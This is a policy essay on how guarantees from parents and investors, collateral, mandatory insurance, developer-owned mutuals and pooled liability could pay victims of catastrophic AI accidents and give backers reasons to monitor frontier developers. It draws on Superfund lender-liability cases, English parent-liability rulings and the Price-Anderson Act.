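*Risk Contagion along Loan Guarantee Chain* examined 405 lawsuits that banks brought against listed Chinese companies after borrowers defaulted on loans those companies had guaranteed. The guarantor's shares fell about 2.3 percent over the 11 days around the announcement of a lawsuit, and 10 percent over the 71 days around it, after adjusting for the wider market. Its risk of financial distress also rose that year, then faded. These figures probably exaggerate the usual effect of a default, because guarantors that paid promptly would not have been sued, and investors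 may have taken the lawsuit as a sign that the guarantor was short of cash.

Some guarantors never recovered. ZhongCheng, one of China's 500 largest private companies, had guaranteed at least 300 million yuan of other firms' debts. It paid 63 million yuan for SinceTech, whose chairman had fled to the United States in 2011. ZhongCheng itself filed for bankruptcy in 2015. Guarantors typically earned a fee of about 4 percent of the loan, little compensation for the risk of having to repay all of it.

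### When an AI accident also hurts the guarantor

A company that owns part of an AI developer and sells it chips could suffer three losses from one accident. Its shares in the developer could become worthless, its chip sales could fall, and lenders could call on any guarantees it had given for the developer's equipment. Victims claiming under its guarantee of the developer's liabilities would then be claiming against a company much poorer than when it signed.

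Suppose a guarantor is worth $100 billion and promises victims up to $10 billion. It passes EPA's test, which requires a guarantor to be worth six times the promised amount. But $60 billion of its wealth is in the developer's shares and $25 billion is in a business that sells chips to AI companies. After a catastrophe, the shares are worth nothing and the chip business is worth $5 billion, which leaves the guarantor with $20 billion. It owes $20 billion on equipment guarantees as well as the $10 billion for victims. If all these claims rank equally, each creditor gets two-thirds of what it is owed, and the victims receive $6.7 billion.

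A better financial test would leave out assets that depend on the developer or on the AI industry. This guarantor would then have $15 billion, one and a half times its promise, and would fail. Alphabet or Amazon would probably pass, since much of their revenue comes from advertising or shopping. The problem is greater for specialized chip suppliers, AI investment funds and founders whose wealth is mostly in their own company. The problem would also grow with the cap, because even a very large company might struggle to pay $200 billion during a crash in AI shares.

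The same losses give the guarantor a strong reason to prevent a catastrophe, since it stands to lose $80 billion before paying victims anything. Such an investor may therefore be motivated to monitor the developer but be an unreliable source of compensation.

### What collateral could do

Collateral can make payment more reliable if the guarantor sets aside safe assets for victims before anything goes wrong. In the example, $10 billion of government bonds held by an independent trustee would let victims collect in full, ahead of the guarantor's other creditors. It would also raise the guarantor's loss under the guarantee from $6.7 billion to $10 billion. Collateral that a guarantor takes from the developer lowers the guarantor's loss.

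In 1986 EPA thought the financial test would be enough, so it did not make parents set money aside. In 1988 it added three alternatives: surety bonds, trust funds and letters of credit. A surety bond works much like a guarantee, but it comes from a company that the Treasury has approved to issue bonds to the federal government. A trust fund must hold the full amount from the start, and if victims draw on it, the site's owner must refill it within a year. Under a letter of credit, a bank promises to pay and then recovers the money from its customer. The letter EPA approved renews automatically each year unless the bank gives 120 days' notice. A bank that became worried about an AI developer could therefore let its letter lapse before the danger had passed, unless the contract let victims' representatives draw the money when the bank gave notice.

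The main objection to full collateral is its cost. If the guarantor could earn 5 percentage points more by investing the $10 billion elsewhere, setting it aside would cost $500 million a year. With a 0.5 percent yearly chance of an accident, the guarantor would expect to pay victims $50 million a year. Many guarantors would refuse such terms. A compromise would be to put $3 billion or $4 billion in trust, leave the rest as an ordinary promise, and require more collateral from guarantors whose wealth depends heavily on AI.

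If a guarantor has to post collateral only once its credit rating falls, it may not have the collateral by then. Wyoming's order to Alpha came too late, and so did the demands on AIG, an insurance company that had in effect guaranteed many mortgage securities. AIG could not meet those demands in September 2008 and needed an $85 billion loan from the Federal Reserve.

The choice of assets matters as much as the timing. Shares in the developer or its chip suppliers, and the chips themselves, could lose much of their value after a major AI accident. Cash and short-term government bonds would be much safer, but a guarantor would probably prefer to pledge shares it already owns.

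## Could a parent or investor see and change what an AI developer does?

A parent that owns an AI developer can demand almost any information from it and replace its managers. The technology companies with minority stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic have seen much technical information but have far less power to act on it than a parent would. Some earn more when the developer moves faster. A backer that takes charge of safety could also become liable for far more than the cap on its guarantee.

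### What backers can see

Suppose a developer's tests suggest that a new model could help someone build a biological weapon. A guarantor can prevent harm only if it hears about the result, understands it and can delay the release. Alphabet can do all of this at Google DeepMind, because it can demand the test results, cut the budget or dismiss an executive who hides bad news. Its main difficulty is that it relies on executives who are also trying to beat OpenAI.

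A minority investor has only the rights that come with its shares and contracts. It can sell its shares in protest against a release, but that won't stop the release, and the investor would still owe money under its guarantee.

The most detailed public account of such rights is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law. The FTC obtained internal documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and about Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff removed many details before publication and often did not identify the company involved, so outsiders can't list all of each investor's rights.

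| What the investor received | Where FTC staff found it | How it could help a guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| A chance to advise the developer | At least one partnership | The guarantor could object to a release, though the developer could ignore it |
| Advance notice of important decisions | At least one partnership | It would have time to object |
| Access to model designs, development methods and testing processes | More than one partnership | Its experts could spot weak tests |
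| Exchanges of engineers | At least one partnership | They could notice problems missing from official reports |
| Sales and financial data | At least one contract required it | It could judge whether the developer could pay damages |

Microsoft also had an observer at OpenAI until 2024 who could attend board meetings but not vote. After Microsoft gave up the seat, a company spokesperson said it would still receive information and that regular meetings would help the companies work together on safety and security.

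These investors build AI models themselves, so they have experts who could understand a worrying test result. But the FTC documents mostly describe commercial uses for the information. One cloud company saw its partnership as a "bridge" to building its own advanced models, and one planned to train its models on its partner's outputs. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model on its own service before offering it on the investor's cloud. This rule gave the investor some control over when models were released, but its purpose was to help sales.

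An investor can take part in a developer's safety process and still not follow it. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint board to review the safety of new models. In 2024 Microsoft acknowledged that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India before the board had reviewed the test.

### Power at Anthropic after its stock market listing

Anthropic's largest outside investors have almost no votes. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon held 14.6 percent and Google 13.4 percent when trading began, all in non-voting shares. Amazon's 12 percent cap limits only when it can convert its notes into shares, so its total holding can exceed that. Even with full voting rights, the two companies could not outvote the founders. According to Rijo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also votes the shares of two charities.

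An investor without votes can still attach conditions to its money, as Google did with revenue targets. A guarantor could set a similar safety condition, such as paying the next $5 billion only after independent testers approve the developer's defenses against model theft. That would put pressure on a start-up short of cash, but much less on Anthropic after its share sales.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Anthropic's Claude models to their cloud customers and keep a fee. Lichtenberg reports that these sales brought in about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that they let the cloud companies see its prices and commercial terms. The companies can learn little from this information about how a model behaves in a dangerous test. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that they might use what they learn about its operations to compete with it,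 which gives it a reason to tell them less.

### Why competition law keeps investors at a distance

US competition law limits how much influence a guarantor can have over a developer it competes with. The Clayton Act forbids share purchases that may substantially reduce competition. It exempts buyers who hold shares solely as an investment and don't use them to reduce competition, so an investor that starts influencing a rival's decisions may lose the exemption. The act also generally bars the same person from being a director or officer of two large competing companies. Google's Gemini models compete with Anthropic's Claude, so Google would take a legal risk by putting one of its executives on Anthropic's board.

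Britain's competition regulator asks whether an investor has "material influence" over a company. It decided in November 2024 that Google had not gained such influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control. An investor that wants to avoid a merger investigation therefore has a reason to keep its influence small.

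Contracts also limit the size of the stakes. Fortune (2026) reports a contractual cap of 15 percent on Google's holding. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that if Google's latest purchase, made in full, would take it over an ownership threshold, Google would receive a note instead of some of the shares.

None of this makes safety monitoring illegal, but test results can also reveal to a rival what the developer's next model will be able to do and when it will be ready. An independent auditor could review the results and tell the guarantor only whether the developer had met an agreed standard. The guarantor would learn less, but the developer would have less reason to withhold information.

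Delaying a release is harder to arrange. If Google asked Anthropic to delay a model, Anthropic might suspect that Google wanted more time for Gemini. If Google offered to delay its own model as well, the agreement could illegally limit competition. Some AI companies have sought antitrust exemptions for agreements to limit development, but Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted their sincerity.

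### When a backer prefers a faster release

A guarantor that can delay a release may not want to. In an invented example, a backer owns 10 percent of a developer worth $1 trillion and also sells it computing power. The developer can release a model now or spend three more months testing it. The extra testing would lower the chance of a $1 trillion accident by half a percentage point, and such an accident would make the developer's shares worthless.

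The delay would reduce the developer's value by $4 billion, and the backer would bear $400 million of that loss. The backer would also lose $300 million in profit on computing sales. The table shows how its preference depends on its other interests. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| The backer's interests | Expected saving from the delay | Cost of the delay | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares only | 500 | 400 | Delay |
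| Shares and computing sales | 500 | 700 | Release now |
| Shares, sales and a $10 billion guarantee | 550 | 700 | Release now |
| Shares, sales and a $40 billion guarantee | 700 | 700 | None |
| A $10 billion guarantee only | 50 | 0 | Delay |

The delay would prevent $5 billion in expected harm to the public and cost the companies $4.3 billion, so it is worthwhile overall. A backer that only owned shares would support it even without a guarantee. A backer that also profits from computing sales would oppose it, and a $10 billion guarantee is too small to change that. A guarantor with no other interest in the developer would favor the delay but would probably have the least influence.

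Other plausible effects on the backer's profits could change whether it supports the delay. If the accident also cost the backer $30 billion in later computing profits, the delay would save it another $150 million in expectation, and the backer with a $10 billion guarantee would break even. If it sold a rival model and gained $200 million from customers the developer lost, it would support the delay, though partly to win those customers rather than to reduce the risk of an accident.

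Amazon and Google both have several of these interests. Lichtenberg values Amazon's Anthropic shares at about $161 billion and Google's at about $147 billion. Anthropic has also promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and about $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, whether or not it uses the computing power. These minimum payments reduce the conflict, because a short delay would not lower them, but the suppliers could still lose sales above the minimum and later contracts. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the filing also revealed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, so a lot of business is at stake.

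Some investors may also expect to lose relatively little if a developer fails. One cloud company wrote in an internal document that if its AI partner ran out of money, it could resell the equipment built for that partner or use it itself. The FTC report also quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying that the company had the rights, people and computing power to continue OpenAI's work if OpenAI disappeared. Both comments are more convincing for an ordinary business failure than for a catastrophe that turned customers and governments against AI.

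### The lender that took over a factory

A guarantor may also avoid getting involved in what the developer does because involvement could make it liable in its own right. That liability would be separate from the guarantee, so the cap would not limit it.

US lenders faced this danger after an appeals court decided *United States v. Fleet Factors Corp.* (Judge Kravitch, 1990). Fleet had lent money to a cloth-printing company in Georgia, with the factory as security. The company went bankrupt, and in 1984 federal inspectors found 700 drums of toxic chemicals and 44 truckloads of material containing asbestos at the factory. The government spent nearly $400,000 dealing with them and tried to recover the money from Fleet.

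The Superfund law protected lenders that did not participate in managing a polluted site. The court held that a lender could lose this protection if its part in the company's financial management was broad enough to suggest that it could influence how the company handled hazardous waste, even if it never used that influence. The government said Fleet had gone much further after the factory stopped printing, by setting prices, deciding when to lay off workers and stopping the company from selling some barrels of chemicals, which then stayed at the site.

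Kravitch wrote that lenders could still monitor any part of a borrower's business, and expected the decision to make them insist on better waste treatment. Critics objected that lenders might instead stay out of a borrower's affairs to avoid being held responsible. The boundary between monitoring and influence was hard to judge, because a lender that monitors a borrower closely and can withdraw its money nearly always has some influence.

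Congress removed the "capacity to influence" test in 1996. Under the new law, a lender could inspect a site, put environmental conditions in a loan and require a clean-up without becoming liable. It would lose its protection if it took control of environmental compliance or ran the site as a manager would. The law largely restored a 1992 Environmental Protection Agency rule, according to Riker Danzig's *Federal Environmental Law Amended to Codify Lender Protections* (2016). A court had struck that rule down because the agency lacked the authority to make it.

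### What happened when lenders became safer

The 1996 law made monitoring legally safer for lenders but also reduced what they could lose from pollution. Bellon (2021), in *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, studied the combined effect by comparing factories in Alabama, Florida and Georgia with factories elsewhere, before and after 1996. The *Fleet Factors* decision was binding only in those three states, so the law should have changed lenders' exposure most there.

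After the law passed, on-site pollution at the affected factories rose by 13.7 percent relative to the others, and they were 17.54 percent more likely to break an environmental rule. Bellon found no clear change in production or in air pollution that the Superfund law did not cover. Pollution rose more among firms close to bankruptcy and for chemicals more likely to lead to an expensive clean-up, where a liable lender would have had most reason to pay attention.

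*Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (2026), the newer version of Bellon's paper, estimates that investment in pollution control fell by 14.7 percent. The 2021 version reported a 36.64 percent drop in production changes that reduce pollution. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but the newer one suggests a smaller effect. The 2026 version also shows that lenders with more liability charged more for loans and may have monitored borrowers by lending for shorter periods.

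These results are evidence against Pitchford's prediction that more lender liability would increase accidents. They also suggest that legal permission to monitor achieves little if the lender has less to lose. But lenders' exposure had no cap before 1996. Bellon also did not observe inspections directly, so some of the improvement could have come from lenders charging polluting firms more instead of monitoring them.

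Higher borrowing costs don't always lead firms to pollute less. Ongena, Qui and colleagues (2026), in *Priced Only When It Hurts*, found that US banks charged polluting borrowers more once regulators began testing whether the banks had enough capital to survive a crisis. The increase was similar to what a borrower would face after a one- or two-step cut in its credit rating, but it did not reduce emissions. This is a reason to combine a risk-based fee for an AI guarantee with inspections and a right to demand changes.

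### English parents that took charge of safety

English courts can hold a parent liable for its own carelessness if it becomes closely involved in safety at a subsidiary. In *Chandler v Cape* (2012), the Court of Appeal made the asbestos company Cape compensate a man who had developed a lung disease after working for one of its subsidiaries, which no longer existed. Cape had known that the subsidiary's factory was unsafe and had known more than the subsidiary about the dangers of asbestos.

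The UK Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to people outside the company in *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019). About 1,800 Zambian villagers said a copper mine had polluted their water, and they sued the local subsidiary that ran the mine and its British parent, Vedanta. The court said Vedanta could be liable if it had supervised, advised on or taken over the mine's operations, but not just because it owned the mine. Vedanta had published environmental standards for the whole group and said it trained staff and enforced the standards. The court decided that the villagers had an arguable case. They settled in 2021, so no court decided whether Vedanta owed them damages.

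The court also said that a parent could be liable if it publicly claimed to supervise safety and then failed to do so. An AI guarantor could become liable this way if it advertised strict monitoring to reassure regulators and then did little. US law gives more protection to parents that stick to ordinary supervision, as *Bestfoods* established for Superfund claims, but American courts can hold a company liable if it takes on safety work for someone else and does it carelessly.

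The risk of such a ruling can outweigh the benefit of monitoring. Suppose a guarantor worth $200 billion has a $10 billion cap, and each year there is a 1 percent chance of an accident with liabilities of at least $200 billion. If the guarantor leaves safety to the developer, it expects to pay $100 million a year. If it takes charge of safety, the chance of an accident falls by half, but after an accident there is a 10 percent chance that a court makes it pay everything it owns. Its expected payment rises to $145 million a year. Leaving safety to the developer would still be cheaper if the chance of such a ruling were only 6 percent.

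A law could reduce this problem by copying the protections that Congress gave lenders in 1996. The law could let a guarantor inspect a developer, demand repairs and enforce safety conditions without risking liability above its cap. The guarantor would still be liable up to the cap, so it would keep the financial stake that the 1996 law took away from many lenders. The law could reasonably withdraw this protection from a guarantor that ordered a dangerous release or hid a serious test result.

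### A model bill that exempts passive investors

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for US states, would make the question of control much more important. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published it in July 2026. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which includes at least 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage within a year. It sets no cap on the damages victims can recover.

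The bill also counts a company as a developer if it controls one through "day-to-day managerial authority" over the development, training, evaluation or release of models. Passive investors and lenders without such authority are exempt, as are individual board members who don't exercise it. The following table applies the test to a backer that does not train the model itself, based on an interpretation of the bill's wording.

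| What the backer does | Likely position under the bill |
|---|---|
| Owns non-voting shares | Exempt |
| Reads test results and sends inspectors | Exempt |
| Has a contractual right to block a dangerous release, but rarely uses it | Probably exempt, though a court might disagree |
| Controls the developer and runs its safety testing or release decisions | Strictly liable as a developer, with no cap |

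This is clearer than the *Fleet Factors* test, because merely being able to influence the developer would not make a guarantor a developer too. The guarantor could therefore do useful monitoring. But the bill gives a parent a reason to leave safety decisions to a thinly funded subsidiary, because limited liability would still protect the parent. Requiring the parent to guarantee part of the subsidiary's liability would restore some of its stake in those decisions without making it run the subsidiary.

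The exemption also covers only the new form of liability. The Future of Life Institute bill leaves other claims in place, so victims could still sue an exempt investor for its own negligence.

### Would a guarantee to victims survive the indemnity ban?

One clause in the bill could interfere with guarantees because it cancels any contract term that requires someone other than a frontier developer to "indemnify, defend, or hold harmless" a frontier developer for liability under the act. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill, says the aim is to protect smaller companies from "predatory contracts". A developer might otherwise require a hospital that uses its model to cover the developer's damages.

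A guarantee made directly to victims would probably remain valid under the bill, because it promises to pay the victims, whereas an indemnity promises to protect the developer. If the guarantor kept its right of recourse, the developer would owe it the money after it paid the victims. The guarantee would also serve the bill's stated purpose of giving victims a remedy, and a rich backer that volunteered would not be in the position of a small customer with no choice.

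This is an interpretation of a model bill, and a court could disagree. A guarantee would be most at risk if the guarantor gave up recourse against the developer, because the developer would then escape part of its debt and a judge might decide that the contract was really an indemnity. A separate promise to reimburse the developer for damages it had already paid would be even more likely to fail. The safest contract would therefore pay only victims or their trustee, keep recourse, and give the developer no right to demand the money for itself.

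The wording may also treat guarantors differently for no good reason. The clause protects only parties that are not frontier developers. Google trains its own frontier models, so it probably counts as one, and the clause would not cancel its promise to indemnify Anthropic. But the clause could void the same promise from Broadcom or a pension fund.

Read literally, the clause might even cancel ordinary liability insurance, since an insurer also promises to indemnify its customer. The institute probably did not intend that. The Superfund law avoids the problem because it bars polluters from transferring their liability by contract but still allows insurance and indemnities. A state that adopted the AI bill could add a similar sentence and expressly allow guarantees payable to victims.

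## How does a capped guarantee compare with insurance and pooled liability?

An insurer would have less reason than a parent or investor to want a fast release, although it would usually know less about the developer. An insurer's loss also stops at a limit, so insurance shares the main weakness of a capped guarantee in the worst accidents. Making rival developers pay the losses above that limit would put far more money at stake, but rivals would lack a parent's power to intervene.

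### Weil's case for mandatory insurance

Several recent bills would have the government license private firms, called independent verification organizations, to check frontier developers' safety. Weil objects that developers would usually choose and pay these verifiers. A strict verifier would lose customers to a lenient one, much as credit-rating agencies competed for business before the 2008 financial crisis. The government could revoke a lenient verifier's license, but it would need much of the expertise it had hoped to get from the private sector in order to identify one.

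Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance and rely on insurers to check for dangers. The developer would still choose and pay the insurer, but an insurer that overlooked a danger could have to pay for the resulting accident. The government would set a minimum amount of cover and make sure insurers could pay claims, but it would not have to decide which models were safe.

The insurer would base its price on what it could observe before an accident, such as how much computing power went into training, how the model did in safety tests and how widely the developer released it. It would charge more where the evidence was poor, so a developer could save money by making its systems easier to test. Each policy would cover the whole company for a year. The insurer would reassess the risk if the developer undertook a new frontier training run or decided to let anyone download a model.

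Insurers have promoted safety in other industries. In 1894 fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, because they had to pay when faulty wiring burned down a building. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how insurers grade communities on how strictly they enforce building codes and set prices to match. Local governments therefore nearly always adopt the codes.

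A fire insurer sees thousands of fires and soon learns which wiring is dangerous, while an insurer of AI catastrophes might go years without seeing one. Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches before they had any record of losses. Insurers can set a price without such a record, but it may not reflect how careful the developer is.

### An insurer's incentives and a guarantor's

Under the monitoring condition, an insurer that could lose $10 billion has as much reason to pay for monitoring as a guarantor with a $10 billion cap. The insurer also has fewer competing interests. In the earlier example, a backer that held shares in the developer and sold it computing opposed the three-month delay, but an insurer with no other interest in the developer would favor it.

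Mandatory insurance could also give the insurer more leverage than a minority investor has. If the law barred uninsured developers from releasing frontier models, an insurer could block a dangerous release by refusing to renew the policy, as long as no other insurer agreed to cover the developer.

However, insurers rarely keep such a large risk to themselves. If ten of them each took $1 billion of the policy, monitoring that cost $50 million and halved a 1 percent risk would save each insurer only $5 million a year. None of them would hire an inspector unless they shared the cost.

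A liability policy also normally pays before the developer spends its own money, while a guarantee of the shortfall pays afterwards. Suppose a developer with $12 billion in assets and a $10 billion policy owes $8 billion in damages. The insurer covers nearly all of it, and the developer pays its deductible and higher premiums later. With a guarantee instead of insurance, the developer would pay the whole $8 billion. Insurance therefore creates more moral hazard, which is why Weil wants developers to bear part of each loss.

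A developer could have both insurance and a capped guarantee. The insurer would pay the first $10 billion, the developer the next $12 billion and the guarantor another $10 billion, so victims could collect up to $32 billion. The insurer would have most reason to study ordinary accidents, while the guarantor would care only about accidents that cost more than $22 billion. This depends on the developer finding insurance, and Sellers reports that Anthropic has warned investors a catastrophe could cost more than insurers can cover.

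### Losses above the policy limit

Weil concedes that for extreme and very unlikely losses, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. Such losses are too unlikely to affect the premium much, and the insurer could not pay for one if it happened.

The concession is too strong if taken literally. An insurer with a $10 billion policy would lose $10 billion in a $1 trillion accident, while an auditor might lose only a client and its reputation. But like a guarantor that has reached its cap, the insurer has no financial reason to stop a $10 billion accident from getting worse.

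To deal with extreme risks, Weil would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones. Public officials would keep watching the dangers that premiums don't reflect, and the government could share the largest losses, as it does under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which limits total payouts to $100 billion a year.

Weil suggests that courts award punitive damages after near misses. Suppose a careless test does $50 million of damage but had a 1 percent chance of causing a $500 billion catastrophe. The expected cost of that catastrophe was $5 billion. A developer with $12 billion could pay that amount in punitive damages, but it could not pay $500 billion if the catastrophe happened.

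This would help when a developer couldn't afford the damages from a catastrophe, because it would pay for the risk it took even if the catastrophe never happened. But it would be hard to prove that the chance was 1 percent rather than one in a million, and at one in a million the expected cost would be $500,000. If the developer were a subsidiary with little money, a parent guarantee could make such awards collectible and give the parent a reason to prevent near misses.

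### A mutual insurer owned by the developers

Trout prefers a single specialist insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. Trout is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which could gain business if governments required AI insurance. Trout (2026) says in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that the original research was complete before Trout joined AIUC, and that the company did not pay for it.

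Trout accepts that insurance has often failed to make customers safer. Some insurers underprice risks to win market share, and some encourage customers to meet requirements without reducing risk, or to hide information. A broad requirement to buy insurance could reproduce those failures, so Trout recommends a narrow one that covers only the catastrophic risks ordinary policies usually exclude. A single insurer would cover the few largest developers. No competitor could undercut it, and it would benefit from any safety research it paid for because its customers would use the results. Trout doubts that such an insurer would appear unless the law required it.

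The newer version, *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* by Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, appeared in September 2026. In it, the mutual would enforce safety standards, have its members review one another's incidents and pool money for safety research. Dattani, Trout and Kvist argue that courts are too slow and that most lawsuits settle, so experts never investigate what went wrong. Dattani and Kvist helped found AIUC, which is worth keeping in mind when weighing the article.

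A mutual could pay for monitoring that no single member would buy. Suppose five developers each put $4 billion into a mutual, and an accident at any one of them would use up the whole $20 billion. Spending $50 million a year to halve one member's 1 percent risk would save the mutual $100 million on average, but each developer's share of that would be only $20 million, so none would do it alone.

Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, take the Philadelphia Contributionship as their model. Benjamin Franklin founded this fire mutual in 1752, when the city's closely packed wooden houses often burned down. It encouraged people to build in brick and improved firefighters' equipment. The comparison is helpful because fire could spread from one house to the next, which gave homeowners good reason to care how their neighbors built. But AI developers, unlike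 those homeowners, are competing to build the most powerful product and cannot as easily see what precautions the others have taken.

The mutual's main conflict of interest is that the companies it inspects also own it. They might agree on low standards that suit them all, or on expensive ones that keep out new competitors. They would also be reluctant to show test results to an insurer whose board included their rivals. Independent directors and inspectors would help, but only if they could overrule the owners.

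Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement with a "pure captive", an insurer owned by a single company that insures only that company. A captive's reserves could help pay victims if the developer could not reach them. But the captive brings in no outside money, and its staff answer to the company they are supposed to check. It resembles the coal companies' self-bonds more than it resembles a parent guarantee, which at least puts another company's assets at risk.

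### Making rivals pay what the developer cannot

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that when a developer causes a catastrophe it can't pay for, the other frontier developers cover the rest. The proposal is based on state guaranty funds, through which healthy insurers pay claims against one that has failed. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, which officials could estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

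Friedman notes that Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion of damage. If a developer with $12 billion caused that much harm, the other developers in the pool would owe the remaining $113 billion. Four equally risky rivals would each pay about $28 billion, nearly three times the $10 billion cap used in the earlier examples. Each would also pay a quarter of any further damage, so they would have a reason to help contain the accident as well as prevent it.

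Friedman expects this exposure to make developers watch one another. They might agree on safety practices and outside audits, or share tools for controlling AI systems, which companies now have little reason to develop for others. Competition law could block this cooperation, so Friedman suggests that the statute include an explicit exemption.

A developer might take more risks if its rivals pay for the consequences. Friedman's main answer is an exhaustion threshold, under which the others pay nothing until the responsible developer has spent all it can, so that developer would lose as much as it would today. A guarantee that covers only the shortfall limits moral hazard in the same way.

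Friedman is less sure that bankrupting the developer is always wise. The developer might be close to an important safety discovery, or a less careful company might buy its technology. The law could therefore start the sharing earlier and treat the rivals' payments as loans. Friedman also argues that judgment-proof developers already shift the losses from their risk-taking onto victims. Sharing would at least move those losses to companies that understand the technology and have reason to complain.

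That argument is strong, but the proposed formula could weaken the incentives. Computing power, model size and revenue measure a developer's size more than its care. A developer that spent heavily on containment would owe as much as an equally large one that spent nothing, unless the formula also included inspection results. The formula does reward staying small, which may reduce risk without making the developer more careful.

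Rivals may also be unable to act on what they learn. Alphabet, for example, can't dismiss an executive at OpenAI. A rival that expected to win the failed developer's customers would expect to recover some of its share of the damages. If the damages reached $1 trillion, four rivals would owe about $247 billion each, which could bankrupt some of them and leave the rest with more to pay.

A parent guarantee could solve one problem with the pooled liability scheme. If a rich group does its AI work in a subsidiary that has only $50 million, rivals will pay for the subsidiary's accidents, and the subsidiary will contribute almost nothing towards theirs. Requiring the parent to guarantee the subsidiary's share would prevent that.

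### The nuclear industry's shared assessments

US nuclear operators already share liability under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator owes up to about $158 million for each reactor it runs, wherever the accident happened. Operators pay no more than about $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

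With about 95 reactors, the insurance and the assessments provide roughly $15.5 billion, or a little over $16 billion with a 5 percent surcharge. The law caps the industry's liability at that amount, and victims of a larger accident would have to rely on Congress for further compensation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also requires operators to show every year that they could pay their assessments, for example with a bond or a letter of credit.

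In an essay on insuring AI, Reddy argues that these assessments gave operators a strong reason to monitor one another, and that they partly explain why the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and compares their performance. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the private cover, also sends engineers to look for hazards.

The institute is an impressive example of companies supervising one another. In 1988 it sharply criticized the managers of Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where operators had slept on duty, and the utility's top executives soon left. But the shared assessments were probably not the main reason the industry founded it in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. An operator could then owe only $5 million per reactor, and utilities had much more to lose if another accident turned the public against nuclear power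 or led the government to close their plants.

Even today's assessment is a modest incentive by itself. Halving a 1 percent yearly chance of owing $158 million saves an operator an average of $790,000 a year. Peer monitoring among utilities also had advantages that AI developers would lack. Most utilities in 1979 had local monopolies, so they could share safety information without helping a competitor. They also had a federal regulator that could shut plants down and had already closed Peach Bottom when the institute intervened.

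Price-Anderson is therefore a good precedent for collecting money from a whole industry, but weaker evidence that doing so makes companies monitor one another.

### Bondholders, taxpayers and controlling owners

Investors in a catastrophe bond put money, say $1 billion, in a trust before any accident. They earn a high rate of interest but lose the money if a specified disaster happens. Victims could count on being paid, because the trust would already hold the cash. The investors would do little monitoring, since each usually holds small pieces of many bonds and has no right to inspect the developer. They would rely instead on a specialist firm's estimate of the risk.

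Defining what triggers a payout is also difficult. The World Bank's pandemic bonds paid out about $196 million for COVID-19, but only after the disease had met a long list of conditions and spread around the world. Investors in an AI bond would want an equally precise trigger, and lawyers could argue for years about whether an AI system had caused a disaster.

Under a government indemnity, the state would promise to pay damages above a certain level and charge the developer a fee based on its risk. A developer with a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion accident would owe about $10 billion a year for full cover. If a $50 million precaution halved the risk, the fee would fall by $5 billion. Like a guarantor's risk-based fee, this would give even a judgment-proof developer a reason to reduce its risk, provided it could afford the fee.

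But nobody can measure the risk that precisely, and an agency would face pressure to keep fees low for a favored industry. The original Price-Anderson Act is a discouraging precedent. It promised up to $500 million of government money per nuclear accident, but based the fee on a reactor's size rather than its safety. The operator of a large reactor might have paid about $90,000 a year, and making the reactor safer would not have lowered the fee.

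LoPucki instead proposes removing limited liability for the people or companies that control a firm. A controlling owner would owe any damages the firm couldn't pay, and wouldn't need inspectors to learn how it was run. The California bankers' decisions to close their banks early suggest that unlimited liability can make owners very cautious.

The effect on AI developers would depend on who counts as a controller. Anthropic's founders probably would, but Amazon and Google would probably owe nothing because their shares are non-voting. The people with the most power would face the largest penalty, but there could be little to collect from them after a catastrophe, as with a founder's personal guarantee. They might also give up formal control before anything went wrong. A capped guarantee from Amazon could pay victims more, even though Amazon has much less say over what Anthropic does.

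### What US policymakers have proposed

Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation has largely stalled in Washington, though this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. The main federal bill on private verification is the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which House members introduced in July 2026. According to Weil, it would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers to audit their risk management and report to federal officials.

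Weil thinks an amendment could connect that system to mandatory insurance, and Congress could just as easily let a developer offer a parent guarantee instead. But if the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

A California bill that would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits failed in 2026. But Connecticut passed a law creating a pilot program in which certification helps a company in court but doesn't fully protect it.

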